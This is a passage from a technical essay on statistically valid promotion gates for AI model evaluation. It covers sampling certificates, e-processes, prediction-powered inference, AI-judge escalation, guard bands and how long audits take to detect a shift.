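The error limit also covers only one test. To keep the chance of any wrong promotion over 100 cycles below 5%, a team can limit the chance in each cycle to 0.05%, which raises the required sample score to about 0.89. The required score is the same when a team tests 20 candidates in one cycle with a total error limit of 1%. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) similarly choose among many configurations of a model by testing each against a required level and keeping only those that pass.

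In the running example, a shift now leaves more candidates undecided. When full scores average 0.90, a sample of 200 certifies promotion for about 80% of candidates. When they average 0.82, it certifies promotion for about 19% and a hold for about 3%. The other 78% are undecided and need more items or the full test. A gate that acted on every partial score would have decided these candidates too, but 17% of all its decisions would have been wrong, with no warning.

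### What the certificate assumes

The team must finish the candidate before it draws the items, and every item in the current full test must have the same chance of selection. If the team replaced 500 items last week, the replacements must be eligible for the draw. The sample must also use the same judge, prompts, settings and harness as the full evaluation.

If a sample looks unusual, the team still can't redraw it. BestRand, a method Ling and colleagues propose in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, does choose among samples. It draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few low-compute probe models score closest to their average on a larger pool. On 44 text benchmarks, this reduced the average error from 3.47 points to 2.92. But the chosen subset is no longer a simple random sample, so the earlier count of possible samples doesn't apply to it. The team can instead keep its first random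 draw and use the probe models' scores as a proxy, as described below.

Every item in the sample has to count toward the score. Suppose the harness crashes on ten of the 200 items and the candidate gets 166 of the other 190 right. Leaving out the crashes gives an accuracy of 0.874, which looks sufficient, but counting them as failures gives 0.83, which isn't. If crashes are more common on hard tasks, the first figure is too high, and the team can't tell from the sample by how much.

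The certificate applies only to the decision that the full test would give, which can still be wrong about real use.

### Evidence that allows early stopping

A fixed sample uses as many items on an obviously good candidate as on a doubtful one. Calculating the ordinary bound after every item and stopping once it is above the threshold can save items, but each look gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by luck. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove a simple version of this. If every look has at least a chance c of a false pass, regardless of earlier results, the chance of at least one false pass in T looks is at least 1 − e^(−cT). With c at 1% and 100 looks, that is 63%. Looks at one growing sample share items, so the error rises more slowly, but it still exceeds the stated 1%.

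An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever the team stops. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the claim under test is true, the e-process's expected value is at most 1 at any stopping point the team chooses from the results so far, like a gambler's capital in a fair or unfavourable game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

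For a promotion, the team bets against the claim that the full score is below 0.80. After each item it updates the evidence E:

new E = old E × (1 + λ(x − 0.80))

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.625, a right answer multiplies the evidence by 1.125 and a wrong one halves it. For a candidate with a full score of 0.80, the average factor is 0.80 × 1.125 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. For a candidate with a lower score, the bet loses on average.

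The team promotes the candidate when the evidence reaches 100, which limits the chance of a wrong promotion to 1%. A second e-process measures the evidence against promotion, and the team holds the candidate if it reaches 100. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also runs tests for two opposing claims, one on behalf of the model and one on behalf of its auditor. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the equivalent rule for confidence bounds and stops once the whole interval is on one side of the limit.

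The factors above assume that the team returns each item to the pool before the next draw. If the team samples without replacement, it substitutes for 0.80, at each step, the share of the remaining items that a candidate at the threshold would answer correctly. After t items with r right answers, that share is (1,600 − r)/(2,000 − t).

With these bets, a candidate with a full score of 0.95 needs about 60 items on average for the evidence to reach 100. One at 0.90 needs about 125, and one at 0.87 about 370. Because this method allows stopping at any time, it needs stronger results to certify a candidate than the fixed sample does. After 174 right answers in 200, the evidence is only about 12, and the best constant bet for that record would have brought it to about 30. The fixed sample certifies the same record at 99%. A team therefore has to choose between the two methods before it sees any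 results.

Each new candidate also needs a new e-process that starts at 1, because evidence about one version does not apply to the next. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) does this for models in training by building up evidence separately in each epoch. Its guarantee against false certification assumes that once a cut-off becomes safe during an epoch, it stays safe until the epoch ends.

### Choosing informative items

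*CELEUS* (2026) combines an e-process with targeted sampling. A surrogate model that takes little compute to run predicts the result on every item, and the method more often selects items where the prediction seems more likely to be wrong. To prevent bias, it divides each correction to the predictions by the item's chance of selection, so an item with half the usual chance counts twice as much. Every remaining item has a minimum chance of selection. Under these rules, a poor surrogate lengthens the evaluation but doesn't invalidate the interval.

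On three benchmarks with 68,000 to 128,000 items each, the method needed between 3,156 and 5,840 labels to produce an interval five points wide, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard e-process with uniform sampling. In a separate simulation with an allowed error rate of 5%, the method's intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time. It uses the same results to group the items and to calculate the interval, which its guarantee doesn't cover.

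These savings may not help a gate that uses most of its resources to run the candidate. The selection rule uses the candidate's outputs on the whole pool, so it saves labels but not model runs. A simpler version with uniform sampling and no surrogate doesn't need those outputs, and it still used 37% to 46% fewer labels than the standard method.

The five-point interval also covers the wider population of questions, so it needs a correction for the size of the pool. With 2,000 items and the paper's settings, that correction is 3.3 points on each side, so the interval cannot be narrower than 6.6 points. A gate that only has to match the full test does not need this correction. The paper leaves evaluation under distribution shift to future work. If the gate only has to match the full test, a team can avoid the problem of shift between cycles by drawing a new sample from the current test each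 time.

### Precision rules and optstop

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that ends evaluations early. It tracks a credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with a stated probability if the statistical model behind it is right. It has two stopping rules:

- **Precision:** the interval is narrower than a set width. In the tests this was five points, with a stated probability of 97%.
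- **Stabilisation:** the interval has almost stopped narrowing, so more data would add little.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. This safeguard delays stopping, which leaves more time for a rare success to appear.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten runs per item. The tool would have cut the number of runs by between 57.2% and 97.3%, with a mean of 81.1%. For right-or-wrong scores, the reduction was 59% to 84%. The score changed by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. Pilditch expects smaller reductions in evaluations with fewer items or fewer runs per item.

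A precision rule stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough, but a gate decision depends on whether the interval excludes the threshold. An interval from 0.79 to 0.83 is narrow enough for optstop to stop, but it contains the threshold of 0.80, so the decision remains open. An interval from 0.86 to 0.98 already supports promotion, though it is too wide for the precision rule. Reaching the target precision can also take far more items than the decision requires. With one run per item and a score near 0.80, a 97% interval five points wide takes about 1,200 independent items by the ordinary formula, six times as many as the sample that certified the candidate that scored 0.87.

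Pilditch also notes that optstop guarantees the interval's width but not how often the interval contains the true score. In a simulation, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. A lower limit above the threshold therefore doesn't certify the decision at the stated level. Both stopping rules assume the items come in random order and are interchangeable within each group.

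AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends that teams first try the tool on completed evaluations, then run it in "shadow mode" alongside full evaluations, and switch to live stopping once they are satisfied with the results. That switch again relies on past agreement, which may no longer hold after a distribution shift.

Another sequential method, from *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), chooses which prompt to run again based on how much another answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty. On two small sets of agent tasks, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading runs evenly across prompts. It brought little benefit on a set of harmful prompts where the model behaved almost identically each time. The method treats the set of prompts as fixed, so it measures variation between runs but not the error from leaving prompts out.

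### Always-valid release

Cho and Sun use an e-process for the related decision of when an AI system should release an answer. The system repeatedly revises its answer, and a checker scores each version. The checker can be wrong, so a high score alone doesn't justify releasing the answer. Their method compares each score with the scores of a pool of earlier wrong answers that also scored well. If few of those scored as high, the evidence for releasing the answer grows. The system releases its answer when the evidence reaches 1/α, and gives no answer if this doesn't happen within a set number of attempts.

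The experiment used programming problems, with ten attempts per problem. The checker had 30 tests for each problem, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was right. With α at 10%, the method released nothing on the 30 problems that the system never solved. It released an answer on 77% of the 148 problems that the system solved at least once, after 6.3 attempts on average, and all those answers were right. A rule based on the model's confidence released wrong programs on 77% of the unsolved problems. Zero errors on 30 unsolved problems is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as 9.5%.

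One unsolved problem shows a weakness in the method: evidence for release can build up over repeated attempts even when every program is wrong. On each attempt, the system's program passed 97% of the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Each attempt multiplied the evidence by about 1.19, so it reached 5.5 after ten attempts, below the limit of 10, and the method released nothing. At the same rate, the evidence would have exceeded 10 at the fourteenth attempt. With α at 20%, the limit is only 5, and the method's one false release in that setting came at the tenth attempt.

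The guarantee assumes that, on a problem the system can't solve, each new score is no more likely to be high than a random score from the pool, whatever the earlier scores were. A system that keeps submitting programs with the same hidden flaw breaks this assumption, and its repeated high scores then look like new evidence when they aren't.

The pool can also go stale, because it comes from past failures. Cho and Sun prove that if the true distribution of the evidence differs from the assumed one by at most ε in total variation at each step, the false-release limit after T steps rises from α to at most

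α(1 + Mε)^T

where M is the most that one step can multiply the evidence by. With α = 10%, M = 2, ε = 0.05 and ten steps, the limit rises to 26%. A promotion gate that draws its own random items doesn't need such a pool, because the draw itself determines how likely a bad candidate is to look good.

### Combining a cheap proxy with a few full results

A team often has some cheap information about every item, such as an AI judge's grade or the results of earlier models. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this information to make the random sample more precise. For a test of fixed size, the estimate is

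estimate = Ȳ(sample) + λ × (ḡ(all items) − ḡ(sample))

Ȳ is the average of the real scores, ḡ is the average of the proxy scores, and λ is the weight given to the proxy. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use an equivalent form to compare two systems, where each score is the difference between the two systems' scores.

Suppose experts grade 200 random answers and accept 86%. An AI judge accepts 91% of the same answers and 90% of all 2,000. The sample seems slightly easier than the full test, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 0.86 + (0.90 − 0.91) = 0.85. The judge is five points too lenient on the sample, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the leniency affects both of the judge's averages.

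A bad proxy can't bias the estimate if the team fixes the proxy and λ before drawing the sample. Over all possible random samples, the proxy's average on the sample equals its average on the whole test, so the correction averages zero. The proxy affects only how much the estimate varies. That variation depends on the differences between the real scores and the weighted proxy:

Var(Y − λg) = Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, g) + λ² Var(g)

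The best weight is λ = Cov(Y, g) / Var(g), which reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between real and proxy scores. If the proxy is uncorrelated with the real scores, the best weight is zero and the team is left with the ordinary sample score. If the team used λ = 1 with such a proxy, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the proxy would add its own variance.

| Correlation | Variance left | 99% margin with 200 items |
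|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.2 points |
| 0.3 | 91% | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5.4 points |
| 0.7 | 51% | 4.5 points |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.7 points |

A correlation of 0.7 thus roughly halves the variance, which has the same effect as drawing about 360 items without a proxy. For a candidate with an estimate of 0.85, the proxy raises the 99% lower bound from 0.794 to about 0.810, which lets the team certify a promotion it otherwise couldn't.

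Teams usually estimate λ from the same sample and calculate the interval with a normal approximation. Gao and colleagues warn that this can fail with small samples or coarse scores, and offer a permutation test that avoids the approximation but assumes symmetric score differences. In simulations for *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the formulas worked well except when there were fewer than 20 labelled items.

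Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) is a closely related estimator from the study of missing data. Zhang and colleagues apply it to benchmarks by fitting a regression that predicts the candidate's result on each item from earlier models' results on that item. Their formula is the one above with λ = 1 and these predictions as the proxy. The predictions require no extra runs of the candidate, whereas an AI judge needs the candidate's answers to all 2,000 items and so might save little when the candidate is an expensive agent.

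Only AIPW still beat plain random sampling for much stronger models, and it did so modestly. Zhang and colleagues fit the regression on the same 50 items they use for the correction, so the estimate is not exactly unbiased, but its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) explains why this family of estimators is robust. It treats cheap ratings on all items and expert ratings on some of them as a two-stage sample. The estimate is valid if either the model of how items were selected for expert rating or the model that predicts expert ratings is correct. A team that draws its own sample knows the selection probabilities exactly, so its estimate is valid even if the predictions are wrong.

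A gate can safely use past results to improve a proxy. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, 2026) improves a proxy with labels from related tasks, then corrects the proxy with labels from the task at hand. This narrowed the intervals considerably when labels were scarce. A gate could treat earlier cycles as the related tasks. If those cycles no longer resembled the current candidate, the proxy would be less useful, but the new random sample would still correct it.

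### How much an AI judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore close to the best such a judge can achieve.

Yes-or-no questions show where the limit comes from. Suppose the judge answers each question itself and marks the candidate wrong when they disagree. If the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, at least half of those disagreements are the judge's mistakes. For a candidate and judge that are both right 80% of the time, the squared correlation is at most 0.375, even if they never make the same mistake, so the judge can save at most 37.5% of the labels. A judge that is clearly more accurate than the candidate can save more, but a team testing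 one of the strongest models may not have such a judge.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the limit allows, and results from 2026 are similar. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between human and AI grades, which makes a sample as informative as one about 1.5 times its size. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested a related estimator on artificial data. With a correlation of 0.1, the interval was almost as wide as without a proxy, and with 0.9 it was 33% narrower. The formula gives a 56% narrower interval at 0.9, but only if the team has proxy scores for vastly more items than it has labelled.

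Teams can also estimate how often a judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails answers, then adjust the score for both rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this older approach with PPI, which corrects the judge's average error without modelling the two rates. Rates carried over from earlier cycles could be wrong if the judge has been updated or the candidate is of a new kind. PPI with a new labelled sample in each cycle avoids that risk.

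### Rare failures

Random samples are much less useful for showing that a failure is very rare. If a failure has a rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in n independent items is 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. A team therefore needs 2,995 items without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If one item fails, the team needs about 4,740 items in total. For a limit of 0.01%, it needs 29,956 items without a failure.

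In the running example, a sample of 200 items with no failures is consistent with up to 28 failures among the 2,000 items, or 1.4%. Even if all 2,000 items pass, the result shows only that the failure rate among similar items is below 0.15%. At $800 for 500 tasks, a test of 2,995 tasks would cost about $4,800 per candidate.

Early stopping doesn't reduce this number. In an e-process against the claim that the failure rate is at least 0.1%, the largest possible bet multiplies the evidence by 1/0.999 after each success. The evidence reaches 20, the level for 95% confidence, after 2,995 successes, and a single failure reduces it to zero. The safeguard in optstop is also too loose for a rate this low. With a target width of five points, it requires an interval narrower than one point, but one point is still ten times the 0.1% failure rate.

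PPI can be misleading when the sample contains no failures. The real scores then don't vary, so the usual method gives the proxy a weight of zero and produces an interval of zero width. The team has to use the exact binomial bound instead, which gains nothing from the proxy. A proxy can still help if it identifies items that are likely to fail, because the team can sample those more often and weight the results to account for their chance of selection, as *CELEUS* does. This doesn't make failures that the proxy misses any easier to find.

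## Full evaluation near the threshold

A random sample can settle many gate decisions, but candidates close to the threshold remain in doubt. TIMEGATE's fallback rule sends a candidate to the full evaluation if its partial score is within ε of the threshold t. This prevents undetected wrong decisions only if ε is large enough to cover the partial evaluation's errors.

### How wide the band should be

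Suppose the partial evaluation is a random sample with standard error σ. A silent wrong promotion happens when the full score is below t but the sample score is at least t + ε, so the sampling error has to exceed ε. This is most likely for a candidate just below the threshold, where the chance is about 1 − Φ(ε/σ). To keep that chance at a chosen level, the team sets

ε = zσ

The multiplier z is 1.645 for a 5% risk, 2.326 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The same width also limits wrong holds, because sampling error is equally likely in either direction.

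In the running example, σ is 0.0268 near the threshold of 0.80, so keeping the risk to 1% requires a band of 0.062. Using the sample alone, the gate then promotes a candidate that gets at least 173 of the 200 items right and holds one that gets 147 or fewer. A certificate based on one random sample also required 173 right answers for promotion.

Other partial evaluations, such as a chosen subset, a cheaper judge or a predictor fitted to earlier models, can also be biased. If the bias is at most b in either direction, the band becomes

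ε = zσ + b

The team has to estimate b from cycles in which it ran both evaluations, and that estimate can become outdated, just as an agreement rate can.

### TIMEGATE's band of two points

In the simulation by Chakraborty and colleagues, the score on the 87-sentence slice has a standard error of about 0.041, so their band of 0.02 covers about half a standard error on each side. Only four possible scores fall inside the band, those from 68 to 71 correct answers.

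A candidate with a full score of 0.79 should fail this gate, but about 23% of the time its slice score is above the band and the gate promotes it without a full evaluation. For a candidate just below 0.80, the chance of wrong promotion is about 31%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a band of about ±0.095, from 0.705 to 0.895. With a band of ±0.02, it would require a slice of about 620 of the test's 872 sentences.

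The wider band would have greatly reduced the saving in the simulation. If every run in the pool scored exactly the average for its amount of labelled data, about 32 of the 90 partial-only cycles would need the full test, compared with five in the simulation. The total would rise from 34 units to 61, and the saving would fall from 66% to 39%.

### The cost of a wider band

The table shows the effect of different bands in the running example, where full scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 around an average of either 0.90 or 0.82. The second column gives the chance of a silent error for a candidate right at the threshold.

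| Band on each side | Highest risk of a silent error | Full tests, average 0.90 | Full tests, average 0.82 | Silent errors, average 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.02 | 23% | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.044 | 5% | 12% | 60% | 1% |
| 0.062 | 1% | 21% | 76% | 0.2% |

With the 1% band, the fallback rate rises from about 21% of candidates to about 76% when the average score drops from 0.90 to 0.82. If a fallback runs only the 1,800 items that the sample left out, the gate uses an average of about 580 items per candidate at 0.90 and 1,570 at 0.82, which is 71% and 22% fewer than the full test. The rule therefore runs more items as candidates approach the threshold, where partial decisions are least reliable.

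Chakraborty and colleagues suggest sequential testing near the threshold as a refinement of their fixed margin. In a simple version, the team adds 400 random items to the first 200 and runs the remaining 1,400 only if the result is still unclear. A bad candidate then has two chances to pass by luck, so the team allows a 0.5% risk at each look. This gives bands of 0.069 after 200 items and 0.035 after 600. With scores around 0.82, the team runs an average of about 1,280 items per candidate, compared with 1,570 when it goes straight from 200 items to 2,000.

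### The fallback rate as a warning

The team sees in every cycle whether the candidate fell into the band, so a rise in the fallback rate is a warning that requires no extra tests. Six or more fallbacks in ten cycles would happen less than 1% of the time at the old rate of 21%, but about 93% of the time at the new rate of 76%. An alarm based on audits can't go off until the next scheduled full evaluation.

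However, the fallback rate measures only how often partial scores fall near the threshold. It can rise because the candidates have become worse, the items harder, or a judge stricter. A change in the test can also make the rate fall while the gate decisions get worse.

Suppose full scores average 0.82, and an update makes the AI judge in the partial evaluation too lenient, adding ten points to every partial score. Partial scores now average 0.92, so the fallback rate drops from 76% to about 11%. The gate wrongly promotes about 20% of all candidates without a full evaluation, while the team saves more on testing and seems to have better candidates. For example, a candidate with a full score of 0.78 typically gets a partial score of 0.88, which is well outside the band.

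Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the fallback forces a full evaluation in the cycles where a shift is most likely to change the decision. That is true if the shift only moves candidates towards the threshold. If the shift biases the partial score, decisions can be wrong even when that score is far outside the band, and the team would find these errors only by running full evaluations regardless of the score.

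A wider band can allow for some bias, but more candidates then need the full test. An allowance of three points widens the 1% band to 0.092. With that band, 43% of candidates need the full test when scores average 0.90, and 92% when they average 0.82, even if the partial evaluation has no bias.

Some biases are too large for this approach. The regressions that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested on much stronger models would need an allowance of 11 points, so the band would run from 0.69 to 0.91 even before allowing for sampling error. With a band that wide, the team might as well run the full test every time.

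### Guard bands in metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a similar rule for deciding whether a product meets its specification. Suppose a steel rod must be at least 100 mm long, but the measurement is uncertain. A laboratory can require a measured length of at least 100.02 mm before it accepts the rod. The extra 0.02 mm is a guard band, which *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) defines as the interval between the tolerance limit and the acceptance limit.

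The standard international guide on this subject is JCGM 106, republished as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It covers both guarded acceptance, as with the rod, and guarded rejection, where the laboratory rejects an item only if the measurement is clearly outside the specification. In both cases, the laboratory still has to accept or reject an item inside the guard band. At a promotion gate, the team can run the full evaluation instead.

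The two kinds of guard band suggest that a gate could protect promotions and holds differently. If the team mainly fears wrong promotions, it can run the full evaluation only for partial scores between 0.80 and 0.862 and hold every candidate that scores lower. With scores around 0.82, this reduces the fallback rate from 76% to about 47%, but the gate would still wrongly hold about 10% of all candidates, the same share as without a band.

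ISO/IEC published the same guidance as *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), which distinguishes consumer's risk, the risk of accepting a bad item, from producer's risk, the risk of rejecting a good one. It also distinguishes acceptance limits set to give a certain probability that a single measured item meets the specification from limits set to give an acceptable level of confidence on average over many items.

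The probability for a single item depends partly on what the laboratory knew before the measurement. For a candidate with a partial score of 0.862, at the upper edge of the 1% band, the chance that its full score is below 0.80 is about 0.05% if full scores average 0.90, and about 1.4% if they average 0.82. A team that sets its band from such probabilities therefore relies on past candidates, and the band can become inaccurate when the candidates change. A band of zσ avoids this problem because it limits the error for any candidate, including one right at the threshold.

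Standards also differ on whether one guard band should apply everywhere. *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules*, by Shakarji and Phillips, discusses a proposal to move away from a universal guard band in ISO 14253-1, which sets the default rule for checking the dimensions of manufactured parts.

The guide republished by OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for all recognized significant systematic effects, so a guard band has to cover only the remaining uncertainty. A team running a gate should likewise correct a known bias first. If an easy subset inflates scores by three points, the team should subtract three points from each partial score and use the band for sampling error and for doubt about the size of the correction. This allows a narrower band, but it cannot correct a bias that the team hasn't noticed.

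### Promote, retain or stop

A gate can also keep an undecided candidate at the same stage and collect more evidence. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, describe such a rule for an online shop's search system, where an AI agent proposes changes to how the system ranks results. The rule estimates each change's gain over the current version, with a confidence interval:

- **Promote** if the whole interval is above zero.
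- **Retain** for more testing if the interval contains zero.
- **Stop** if the whole interval is below zero.

The full ladder has four stages. The first replays old search requests, and the second uses copies of live requests, without showing users the new results. Both score the results with a model that predicts user behaviour. The third is a small, short randomized experiment on real users, and the fourth is a larger, longer one. A change must pass every stage the team uses before it is eligible for deployment, and a person must approve it before any user sees it.

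The width of the retain zone adapts to the noise, unlike a fixed margin of 0.02. The ladder also reverses the fallback rule. A clear success at one stage leads to a test that takes more resources, while an unclear result leads to more data from the same test. A wrong promotion from an early stage wastes an experiment but doesn't release a bad change. A wrong stop goes unnoticed because the change never reaches real users. The rule uses ordinary intervals, so repeated looks at a retained candidate give it extra chances to pass by luck.

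In the reported experiments, regional limits on data access ruled out the first stage, so testing began with copies of live requests. Across three tasks, the agent ran 454 test groups at this stage and promoted 13 candidates. Even if no change had any effect, about 11 of the 454 groups would have 95% intervals entirely above zero by chance. The agent repeated some promising settings, so the 13 successes may not be mostly luck, but a success at this stage is weak evidence by itself. In the second task, only one of the eight promoted candidates went on to show a significant gain in the large experiment.

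Two candidates from the first task show how large a proxy's errors can be. The table gives their estimated gain in orders at each stage.

| Candidate | Predicted from live requests | Small online experiment | Large online experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45.9% | 15.5% | 2.7% |
| B | 61.6% | 29.8% | 2.2% |

Candidate B looked better at the first two stages but had the smaller final gain. Wang and colleagues compare only the direction of the effects across stages because the measures, traffic and time periods differ. Even so, a gate that required a 5% gain would have promoted both candidates on their predicted scores, and full evaluation within any reasonable band around 5% would not have caught the error. Separately, the model's average prediction for orders was only 3.5% below the observed average, so a proxy can predict the overall level well and still greatly overstate the effect of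 a change.

A rule that adapts to noise requires a measurement of that noise. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar system for recommending posts and videos in a gaming app. The system is designed to set the required gain to the larger of a fixed minimum and a multiple of the variation between repeated runs. In the audited configuration, the noise measurement was switched off, leaving only the fixed minimum. A single lucky run could then change the baseline model for later experiments. The paper proposes a "calibration required" state in which the system can't promote a candidate until it has repeated the evaluation. A promotion gate could apply the same principle by running the full evaluation whenever it has no current estimate of σ.

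### Escalation between AI judges

An evaluation with AI judges can apply the fallback to individual items instead of whole candidates. A cheap judge grades each answer and reports its confidence, and a stronger judge takes over if the confidence is below a cut-off. The team has to choose the cut-off from labelled examples, which raises the same problem as a calibration phase.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method with a statistical guarantee. A judge compares two answers, and its verdict counts as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators. To estimate the judge's confidence, the method has the judge imitate several annotators, each with different example preferences, and measures how strongly the imitations agree.

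The method then sets the cut-off with a few hundred human labels, usually 500. It starts with a very strict cut-off and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human ones and calculates an exact binomial upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops before this bound exceeds the allowed rate. If several judges form a chain, each one gets a share of the allowed failure probability and its own cut-off, based on the examples that the earlier judges passed on. If even the last judge isn't confident enough, the chain gives no verdict.

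One experiment used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The target was 85% agreement with humans, and the guarantee allowed failure in 10% of calibrations. A chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 63.2% of comparisons. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. GPT-4 met the target in only 54.4% of splits when its cut-off was chosen from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper bound.

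The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the later ones. To test the guarantee on unseen chatbots, Jung and colleagues split the data so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and test sets.

| Target agreement | Actual agreement | Comparisons with a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
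| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The method still met its targets, though at the 85% target it gave verdicts on fewer comparisons than in the test without this shift, where it gave verdicts on 63.2%. This is encouraging, but the shift was probably mild because the researchers divided the chatbots at random, so both sets likely contained weak and strong ones from the same period. A team that moves to a much stronger base model faces a larger shift, which neither the theorem nor this test covers.

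At the 90% target, the chain gave no verdict on more than two-thirds of comparisons. Human annotators agreed with each other less often on these, so they were harder cases. If a team leaves them out of a gate evaluation, the candidate's score covers only the easier comparisons. People would have to judge the harder ones to complete the score.

### How many labels a cut-off needs

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of two judges. The first, JEV, is a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. It costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for the second judge, GPT-6 Astra. The chain accepts JEV's verdict if JEV's confidence is high enough and otherwise uses GPT-6's. With a confidence cut-off of 0.9, fixed in advance, the chain sent 31% of 1,610 new comparisons to GPT-6. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared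 with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

To find how many labels a team needs, they repeatedly drew small labelled samples from 1,850 comparisons, chose a cut-off with each sample and tested it on the rest. They wanted the chain to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. Choosing the cheapest cut-off whose observed loss was within that limit failed in 40% to 50% of draws, regardless of the number of labels. A stricter rule required

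d̄ − 1.645 s/√n ≥ −0.02

d̄ is the chain's average gain or loss compared with GPT-6, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of labels. This rule failed in about 5% of draws with 96 labels.

More labels didn't help the simpler rule because the samples mixed two different benchmarks. Most comparisons came from RewardBench, where JEV is about as accurate as GPT-6 and a low cut-off is safe. The same cut-off let through many errors on JudgeBench, which requires more reasoning. Applying the stricter rule to each benchmark separately reduced the failure rate to 0.6% with 96 labels. A promotion gate with a biased partial evaluation could similarly set separate bands for small updates and new base models, since one allowance for bias may not suit both.

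The stricter rule can accept a cut-off on too little evidence when errors are rare. If the chain and GPT-6 are right on exactly the same labelled examples, s is zero and the rule accepts the cut-off, even with very few labels. If the chain makes no errors that GPT-6 would have avoided on 100 labelled examples, an exact binomial bound only limits the rate of such errors to below about 3% of comparisons, which doesn't rule out a loss of more than two points.

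Li and colleagues tested the chain live on two new sets of reasoning problems, choosing each cut-off with 100 labels and the stricter rule. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the 570 test comparisons, and GPT-6 on 90.2%. The chain matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of the comparisons, so it saved only about a quarter of the fee. As with a promotion gate, most of the saving disappeared on the harder cases.

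The chain also misses errors that JEV makes with high confidence. In comparisons where its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was wrong 7.9% of the time when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, and 1.5% of the time when the right answer was. On general answers without a reference text, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but it matched the human labels only 53.5% of the time. Its confidence on these answers was no better than chance at identifying its errors, so no confidence cut-off would help.

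Escalation cannot correct errors that both judges make. On JudgeBench, JEV got 75 of 350 comparisons wrong, and GPT-6 made the same mistake on 15 of those 75. If a gate used GPT-6 for its full evaluation, it would count JEV's answers on those 15 as correct.

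## How long a shift goes undetected

When a shift biases the partial evaluation, wrong decisions can occur far outside the fallback band, where only an audit can reveal them. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the audit period N as TIMEGATE's "worst-case detection latency", but N is the longest possible delay only if the partial and full evaluations disagree in every audited cycle after the shift. In that case, a team using N=10 would learn within ten cycles that the partial evaluation had stopped working.

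An audit tests only the current candidate. If the partial evaluation wrongly promotes a candidate in cycle 43, the audit in cycle 50 compares the partial and full evaluations' decisions about a different candidate, and those may well agree.

### Delay and silent disagreements

Suppose a shift comes just after an audit, and from then on the two evaluations disagree on each candidate independently with probability d. The number of audits up to the first observed disagreement then averages 1/d. Since audits are N cycles apart,

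average detection delay = N / d

Each of those audits follows N − 1 cycles without one, and these contain (N − 1)d disagreements on average. The total before the first observed disagreement is

average silent disagreements = (1/d) × (N − 1)d = N − 1

The number of errors a shift causes before audits detect it does not depend on the disagreement rate. A severe shift causes errors faster than a mild one, but audits also find it sooner.

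In the running example, the probability of disagreement, d, rises to 0.17 when full scores fall from around 0.90 to around 0.82. If every tenth cycle is audited and the first audit follows nine unaudited cycles, the first observed disagreement comes about 59 cycles after the shift on average.

| Audit period | Delay if d = 50% | Delay if d = 17% | Delay if d = 5% | Silent disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
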